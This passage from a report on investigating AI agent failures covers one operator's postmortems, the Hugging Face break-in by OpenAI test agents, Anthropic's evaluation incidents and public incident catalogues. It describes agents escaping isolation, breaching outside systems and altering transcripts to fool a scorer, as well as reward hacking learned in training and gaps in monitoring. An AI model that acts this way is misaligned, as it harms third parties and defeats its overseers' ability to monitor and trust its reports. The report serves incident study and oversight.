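Wu would also add two fields to the reports that Ezell and colleagues propose, one for how long the failure went unnoticed and one for who noticed it. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70 per cent of them.

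In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing, and Wu ruled out six explanations in turn. During those weeks, the operating system was blocking some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that were recorded as normal in the diagnosis. The tools now report when the operating system blocks them, which serves the same purpose as ICAO's rule on unavailable information.

### How a malformed character became a news story

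One of the assistant's nightly jobs looks for themes across about 290 notes. Its most instructive failure went as follows:

1. A note copied from the web contained a malformed character, which cut short a request to a language model. The server replied with an error.
2. The job's logging function wrote the error message into the same output that the next stage read as content. That stage stored the error as if it were a finding.
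3. A second model call, with a prompt to find connections between the notes, received the error messages. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
4. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis, and the real break-in came later and was unrelated. The malformed character was the trigger and the misdirected log was the amplifier. The concealer is less clear, but on one reading it was the lack of any check for error messages among the collected notes, since the finished digest looked like any other.

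Wu cleaned up malformed characters and added warnings to the prompts, but the most important repair was a small edit that sent error messages to a separate output. If Wu had only removed the bad character, the system could still have turned the next server error into another story. The model that wrote the digest could not have diagnosed this problem by critiquing its own work, because its input contained the error messages but not the logging code.

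According to Wu, every failure that recurred had a fix that addressed only the trigger. Countless outside events can start a failure, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its owner can change them.

### Audits that stopped repeats

Partway through the eight weeks, Wu compared the first 15 incidents with the system's daily audit. The audit as it stood before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it had no relevant check because nobody had thought of one. Wu then scored the checks added after each incident and rated 13 of the 15 at least half effective against the same class of failure. Wu concludes that audits prevent repeats but do not predict new kinds of failure.

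The zero partly follows from how Wu chose the incidents. A problem that the audit caught in time would not have become a silent failure, so it would not be among the 15. Wu says this about the automated tests, but it also applies to the audit. The 87 per cent is a judgement about failures that have not happened yet, though Wu has some support for it. Wu tests each new check by deliberately breaking the system to see whether the check reacts. One such test revealed that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and passing every time.

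The percentages come from one system on one computer with an unusually attentive owner, so they may not hold elsewhere. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet. The two parties who ran the system classified its failures themselves, without an independent coder, and Claude helped write the postmortems and drafted the paper. Wu has published the postmortems and the code, so an outsider can check the dates and counts, but would have more trouble finding a cause that both writers of a postmortem had overlooked.

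A system with one human operator also has no managers or departments to investigate. The Hugging Face case has plenty of both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI intended the agents running these models to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They began using the service to leave one another messages, and they also exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

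There they found login credentials that other people had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took more credentials, some internal data and private code.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data were affected. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began investigating after an alert about the company's research systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies established who was responsible by comparing their records.

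OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI safety, and each published a copy of the independent investigation on its own site.

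### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI had nearly all the evidence a developer can have. It searched millions of training and testing records, including reasoning traces, and had its security alerts and the preserved storage of the package service. It could also run new experiments. OpenAI retained the security company CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers and validate key findings. As in cybersecurity generally, retaining an investigator to assist lawyers can keep the investigator's own report confidential.

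Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces. They spoke with nine researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of an OpenAI model for their analysis.

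OpenAI had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that tends to leave out agents that found the board and did not attack. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main board. With the wider set, they could estimate how common the behaviour was. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the forum LessWrong.

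The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and how the behaviour arose in training.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported the first public explanation, that the agents were looking for test answers, and suggested that the agents might not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's postmortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

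Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They did not submit these answers because they had read the benchmark's published paper and assumed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not running this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

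This account is better supported because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going, and because it draws on messages between agents as well as reasoning traces. Hugging Face's logs would look much the same under either motive, but the right fix depends on the motive. For example, storing test answers more securely would not have stopped agents that wanted information about the scorer.

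The traces also show that many agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help their "peers".

The two reports agree that impossible tasks contributed. No model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among these unsolved tasks. The exact number of impossible tasks is uncertain, but the benchmark's creators estimate that it is 30 to 40 per cent of the total. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. This finding overlaps with the one about unsolved tasks, because an agent with an impossible task never reaches a solution that would let it stop.

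### Training as a cause

Only OpenAI could investigate the model's training. It found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around the limits of a task. In one training exercise, an agent had to set the time shown on a post, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent took control of more of its environment than OpenAI had intended, changed the time, and got the reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that led to the model.

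That makes training a plausible root cause, which logs from July could not record. Retraining the model without those rewards would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want outsiders to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address its causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

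After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model was given the system prompt and scaffolding from a commercial product. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, but they compare behaviour under different conditions, and the training explanation lacks such a comparison.

### Warnings before the break-in

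The agents had been leaving messages in the package service since May. The table lists what people at OpenAI learnt before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to OpenAI's report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learnt | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | Responders to an alert found ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
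| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, blocked the known flaws, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service had come online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight may make the May messages look more alarming than they did at the time, but it is a weaker excuse for July, when responders had already found an administrator-level compromise.

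OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or what it meant, when they dealt with the July compromise. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had observed it a month earlier. The report does not explain why the leaders had not learned of it.

In Wu's terms, the July repair dealt mostly with triggers. OpenAI closed the known flaws and removed a shared credential. The amplifier was a service that agents still shared even though they were supposed to be isolated. The concealer was that nobody in charge was following what the agents wrote to one another.

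OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is useful evidence about whether the monitoring would catch a repeat of the incident. But OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident, so the claim has the same limitation as Wu's 87 per cent and is little evidence about whether the monitoring would catch a new kind of failure.

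### Transcripts that the agents altered

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions while running, to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, and they say they could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts that came from OpenAI and that Wijk and colleagues took to be the real ones. Perhaps the monitors use a separate log, but neither report says so. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not raise the question.

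The investigators describe other gaps in their evidence in detail. They estimate that it covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent under review. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol too, so the analysis lacked the cross-check by a different model family that the US agencies later recommended. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

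OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited verbatim reasoning excerpts to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders in when they made some editorial decisions, but they stand by their findings. Another LessWrong commenter blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asks for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The complaint is fair about the scope, because OpenAI had to agree to it while under investigation. But the findings do not read as OpenAI's preferred version, given the altered transcripts and the different account of the motive.

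### Two shorter reports on tests that went wrong

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, states that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs in the three incidents.

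Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence had been available for months before anyone looked for it. The Claude models had wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, so a clear signal that a system is real might have helped. The failures at OpenAI need a different fix, because many agents there recognised that they had left their task and continued anyway.

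The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported on its July test, in which 10 of 122 runs included unauthorised actions. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations. An evaluator like the institute is independent of the company that built the model but runs the test itself, so it may also have to investigate its own mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report in noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. OpenAI thinks the habit its agents showed in the Hugging Face case grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. If other developers' agents do the same, something more general than one company's training may also contribute.

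### The reports against the fields of an aviation report

The table compares the longer investigations, and Anthropic's, with the main headings of an ICAO report. The entries for Wu describe the required postmortems as a group.

| Aviation field | Wu | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The system's operator, with an AI model | The developer | Three outside researchers | The developer |
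| History of the event | To the minute where logs allow | Dated events from April to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July | Incidents from April onwards |
| Recorded evidence | Logs and code | Training and test records, reasoning traces, security alerts | Transcripts, reasoning traces and agents' messages | 141,006 test runs |
| Harm | What the user experienced | Systems and data that agents reached | Extent of the compromise out of scope | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
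| Immediate cause | End of the causal chain | Agents exploited software flaws and exposed credentials | Agents chose to join the attack | Models acted on real systems as if simulated |
| Deeper causes | Amplifier and concealer | Training rewards, impossible tasks, persistence, shared service | Impossible tasks, a false assumption about scoring, help for peers | Internet access from test environments |
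| Management | One operator | Under separate review | Out of scope | Takes responsibility for the fixes |
| Unknown information | Refused access now marked as such | A few statements that it found no evidence | Long list of gaps and doubts | Promise to update the account |
| Recommendations | New checks and rules | A plan for its own systems | Company's repairs out of scope | Own changes, and similar reviews by other developers |

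Hugging Face could see from its own logs what the agents had done there, but the assumption about the scorer appeared only in the agents' reasoning and messages. The training rewards were visible only in OpenAI's records, and no outsider has tested the explanation that relies on them. The outside investigators were able to correct the account of the motive and report the altered transcripts because they had the raw material as well as independence. A panel with only OpenAI's published report would have had little reason to doubt either point.

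The management row is the emptiest. None of these reports explains why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, what those who approved the restart on 7 July knew, or whether deadlines influenced either decision. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, also finds that broader questions about standards, controls and governance remain open. The NTSB asked Boeing's staff questions of this kind after the door plug accident. Wijk and colleagues interviewed staff too, but asked about the agents and the datasets, because OpenAI's own decisions were outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

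## Catalogues of public incidents and what they leave out

Few agent failures get an investigation like the one at OpenAI. Most become public through a news story, a security advisory or a user's post, and outsiders rarely see the logs. Several organisations collect these accounts in catalogues so developers can check whether something similar has happened before.

### How the Agent Incident Registry builds a record

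*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue specifically of agent incidents. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a permanent identifier, a source that the curators retrieved, and a word-for-word quotation that establishes what happened. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so the curators left them out of the counts.

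The curators answer three questions separately:

- Who acted? The agent may have acted, someone may have attacked the AI system, or a person may have acted on its output. In two records, the source only drew a response out of the system.
- How did the event become known? It may be an attack seen in the wild, a safety failure with no adversary, a flaw that someone disclosed responsibly, or a research demonstration.
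- Did a real party suffer harm?

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, while the Replit deletion counts as realised harm. The second and third questions can also have different answers. For example, one research demonstration counts as realised harm because its code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

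If the source doesn't give enough information to fill in a field, the curators explicitly mark the value as missing. For example, when an article doesn't mention a guardrail (a control meant to stop harmful actions), they record "unknown", not "none".

A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public site, calls the collection "verified", which in practice means that somebody checked the source. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records with the first labels in view. This was not an independent test, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no measure of agreement. They marked the answer to "who acted?" as debatable in 113 records. The share of agent-acted records with realised harm could range from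 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how those cases are decided. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Why 24 per cent is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative system, such as one built on a language model, took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. The table totals their counts by how each event became known.

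| How the event became known | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the wild | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Safety failure, no adversary | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

The share of records that involve realised harm depends mostly on how many researchers' reports are in the collection. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 19 per cent without any agent becoming safer. One website, embracethered.com, supplies 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site the share is 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it is 40 per cent.

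The 79 and 89 per cent figures aren't failure rates either. An agent's mistake usually makes the news because it hurt somebody, and no catalogue counts successful runs. Kumar and colleagues cite ASRS and VCDB as precedents for not inferring rates from reports.

The mix of disclosure routes also affects comparisons between levels of autonomy. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records for assistants, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. But 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records are safety failures or events seen in the wild, compared with 7 of the 83 records for assistants. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, the share of records with realised harm no longer rose steadily. It was 42 per cent for assistants, 34 per cent for semi-autonomous systems and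 45 per cent for fully autonomous ones. Some of the reweighted groups rest on one or two records, so this does not show that autonomy is harmless.

The full catalogue has 92 safety failures with no adversary, 87 of them with realised harm. That count includes more than language-model agents. Subtracting one published count from another shows that 44 of the 92 involved non-generative machines that act physically, a category that includes self-driving vehicles. In 10 more, the agent was not the one that acted. The remaining 38 are in the table.

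Even 38 cases are enough to reveal a gap in testing, because developers don't need to know how often a failure occurs to see that they should test for it. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instructions. An agent could pass all of them and still delete the records of customers who share an email address.

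### What the general databases ask

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI, but it already holds many agent cases. Its record of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, has 12 reports attached. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the database's rules. An editor enters a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The form has no field for the cause, but researchers have added optional classifications, one of which covers known or possible causes of failure.

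Atherton and McGregor tell editors to avoid "Unknown" tags and leave a name out if the sources don't support one. This makes the database easier to search, but a later reader can't tell whether an editor looked for the missing name.

Their rule on near misses also limits what readers can learn about safeguards. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies as near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The incident records normally exclude proof-of-concept attacks too. The database therefore contains many cases of safeguards failing and few of them succeeding, so nobody could use it to estimate how well a safeguard works.

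One advantage of the database over the Agent Incident Registry is that editors save the full text of each source, so researchers can code the articles again to answer questions that nobody anticipated. The registry keeps a link and a short quotation, and links can break.

The OECD uses software to build its monitor from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models decide which events are incidents or hazards. When an event enters the monitor, another model uses three articles to write a summary and record the type of harm, severity and affected groups. New articles are added to an event for only about four days, and findings about causes usually come later. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face break-in six weeks after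 the attack, so coverage of that report would probably have become a separate event. The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it is still developing a form for people to submit incidents directly.

The table includes two more catalogues that Kumar and colleagues compared with their own. AIAAIC is a manually curated collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies new labels to records from the AI Incident Database. These labels make the records easier to sort but add no new evidence.

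| Catalogue | What counts as an entry | Main fields | How the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Event or flaw involving an agent | Who acted, disclosure route, harm, autonomy, trigger, guardrail | Required, with "unknown" allowed |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm | Date, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | Optional classifications |
| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard in the news | Harm, severity, affected groups, country | No explicit field |
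| AIAAIC | Incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | No explicit field |
| MIT tracker | Relabelled AI Incident Database record | Causal and risk categories, severity | No explicit field |

Kumar and colleagues have an interest in making their registry look distinctive, but documents from the operators of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor support the comparison with those two catalogues.

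### What companies disclose, and how late

The security company Manifold examined how much companies reveal when an agent takes a harmful action that its operator did not intend. Its Agent Incident Ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of these incidents (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12 per cent (about seven).

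Manifold also found that 92 per cent of "core details" about the agents' setup, including the model version, system prompt and reasoning settings, were not fully disclosed. IT Brew does not explain how Manifold scored partial answers, which could change the figures considerably. For example, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face discusses training rewards and impossible tasks but not why staff restarted the tests. One scorer might count that as full disclosure of the root cause, and another might not. Manifold specialises in AI security, so it stands to gain if companies seem to reveal too little. Until others can apply its scoring rules, the percentages are best read as a vendor's estimate.

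The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that this was too long, though he accepted that the right interval depends on the incident and how long repairs take.

A seventy-day delay can include the time to notice a failure, investigate it and decide to publish. For Anthropic's earliest incident, most of the delay passed before anyone noticed the failure. According to Lowenstein Sandler, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the test machines were connected to the internet until additional monitoring revealed it.

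Researchers documented OpenAI's "wiki incident", in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while facing criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the incident resembled others it had already described, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

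Both accounts could be true. OpenAI says it handled the Hugging Face break-in with an ordinary security playbook and disclosed it the day after it began working with the victim. It had no such playbook for the wiki, so it could choose whether to disclose, and another disclosure would have been embarrassing at the time.

The true median is probably longer than 70 days. Incidents that companies never disclose have no delay to measure, and an incident from September could enter the ledger by 30 October only if somebody made it public within two months. Even with a 70-day delay, a victim with the usual 90 days of logs would have less than three weeks to save the evidence.

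### What users report without a prompt

Users see failures that companies never disclose, but a catalogue can include only the ones users report. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user had not expected. They excluded outages and tasks the agent was simply unable to do. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, including ignoring an instruction, claiming work the agent had not done, and continuing to run without making progress. Two annotators checked a sample without seeing the labels assigned by software, an independence that the registry's second reviewer lacked. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.71.

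Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant first described, without help, a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 gave a specific account, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant next read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. With these prompts, participants reported similar experiences for all 23 categories.

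The number of people who recalled a category unaided had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the share who later recognised it. The clearest example was excessive flattery or apology, which nobody in the survey mentioned unprompted, although 13 of the 16 people given that scenario had experienced it.

Mittal and colleagues consider two explanations for the nine missing categories. Participants may never have experienced those failures, or they may have been unable to remember them without a cue. They reject the first because at least one participant recognised each category. Some categories were still rare, however. Only 1 of 14 participants had experienced an agent exposing private information.

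The design also exaggerates the effect of memory. The opening question called for one experience, while the scenarios covered five categories. If 36 people each named one category and their choices were spread evenly at random, they would cover only about 18 of the 23. People may remember an agent's flattery but choose a more serious failure when asked for one example. Someone given a vivid scenario can also mistake a vaguely similar experience for the same thing, which would inflate the prompted answers.

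People filling in a blank box on a form will leave out a failure if they forget it or don't think it worth mentioning. Either way, a specific question might prompt them to report it. If the software firm asked, the florist could say whether the agent had checked with her before deleting anything and whether its final message matched what it had done.

Prompts can't help users report what they never saw, such as the florist's 50-line limit. Participants expected the failures they rated as most severe, such as bypassing a security control, to be among the hardest to notice, so the form also needs a part for the software firm to complete.

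### Why the causal fields are empty

Tool access is unknown in all 487 records of the Agent Incident Registry, so nobody can use the registry to study how often agents had more access than they needed. In 390 records, the sources don't establish whether a control worked. Kumar and colleagues left both fields out of their analysis, along with how much authority the agent had, whether its action was reversible, and the size of any financial loss.

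| Field | How often it is missing | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | All 487 registry records | Nobody asks the people who know |
| Whether a control worked | 390 of 487 registry records | Public sources rarely cover it, especially if the control held |
| Exact model and version | About 52 of Manifold's 59 incidents | The company knows but does not publish it |
| Full root cause | About 45 of Manifold's 59 incidents | Withheld in some cases, never established in others |
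| Reasoning trace | Not counted | Withheld as sensitive, or already deleted |

Lack of logging is a weak explanation for missing details in incidents that involve large developers. Anthropic could still describe, months later, the reasoning that led one of its models to conclude that a real package registry was part of a simulation. A company normally knows which model it was running, so if the version number is missing, the company usually either chose not to publish it or didn't think to. Lack of logging is a more plausible explanation for small deployers and victims, who may have kept no records.

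Secrecy explains more of what is missing, and some of it is justified. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows why access matters. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR has transcripts for the 18 from its own evaluations, but another 24 come from public documents, which METR warns often lack the detail needed to grade an incident with confidence.

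The simplest explanation for missing details about tool access is that nobody asks for them. The registry has a field for tool access, but curators have to fill it in from a published source whose author may never have thought about permissions. Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026) has fields for a link, a description of up to 2,000 characters and a contact address, so an engineer who knew exactly which credentials the agent had could submit a case without being asked about them. This information often isn't very sensitive. For example, "the agent could permanently delete customer records" reveals no password or trade secret.

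The registry uses "unknown" for all of these situations. It would be more useful to record why the value is missing, such as "withheld", "not logged" or "not asked". A regulator could then tell whether to require disclosure, longer retention or a better reporting form. The company would have to supply the reason, because a curator working from a news article can't tell whether the company is withholding a system prompt or has deleted it.
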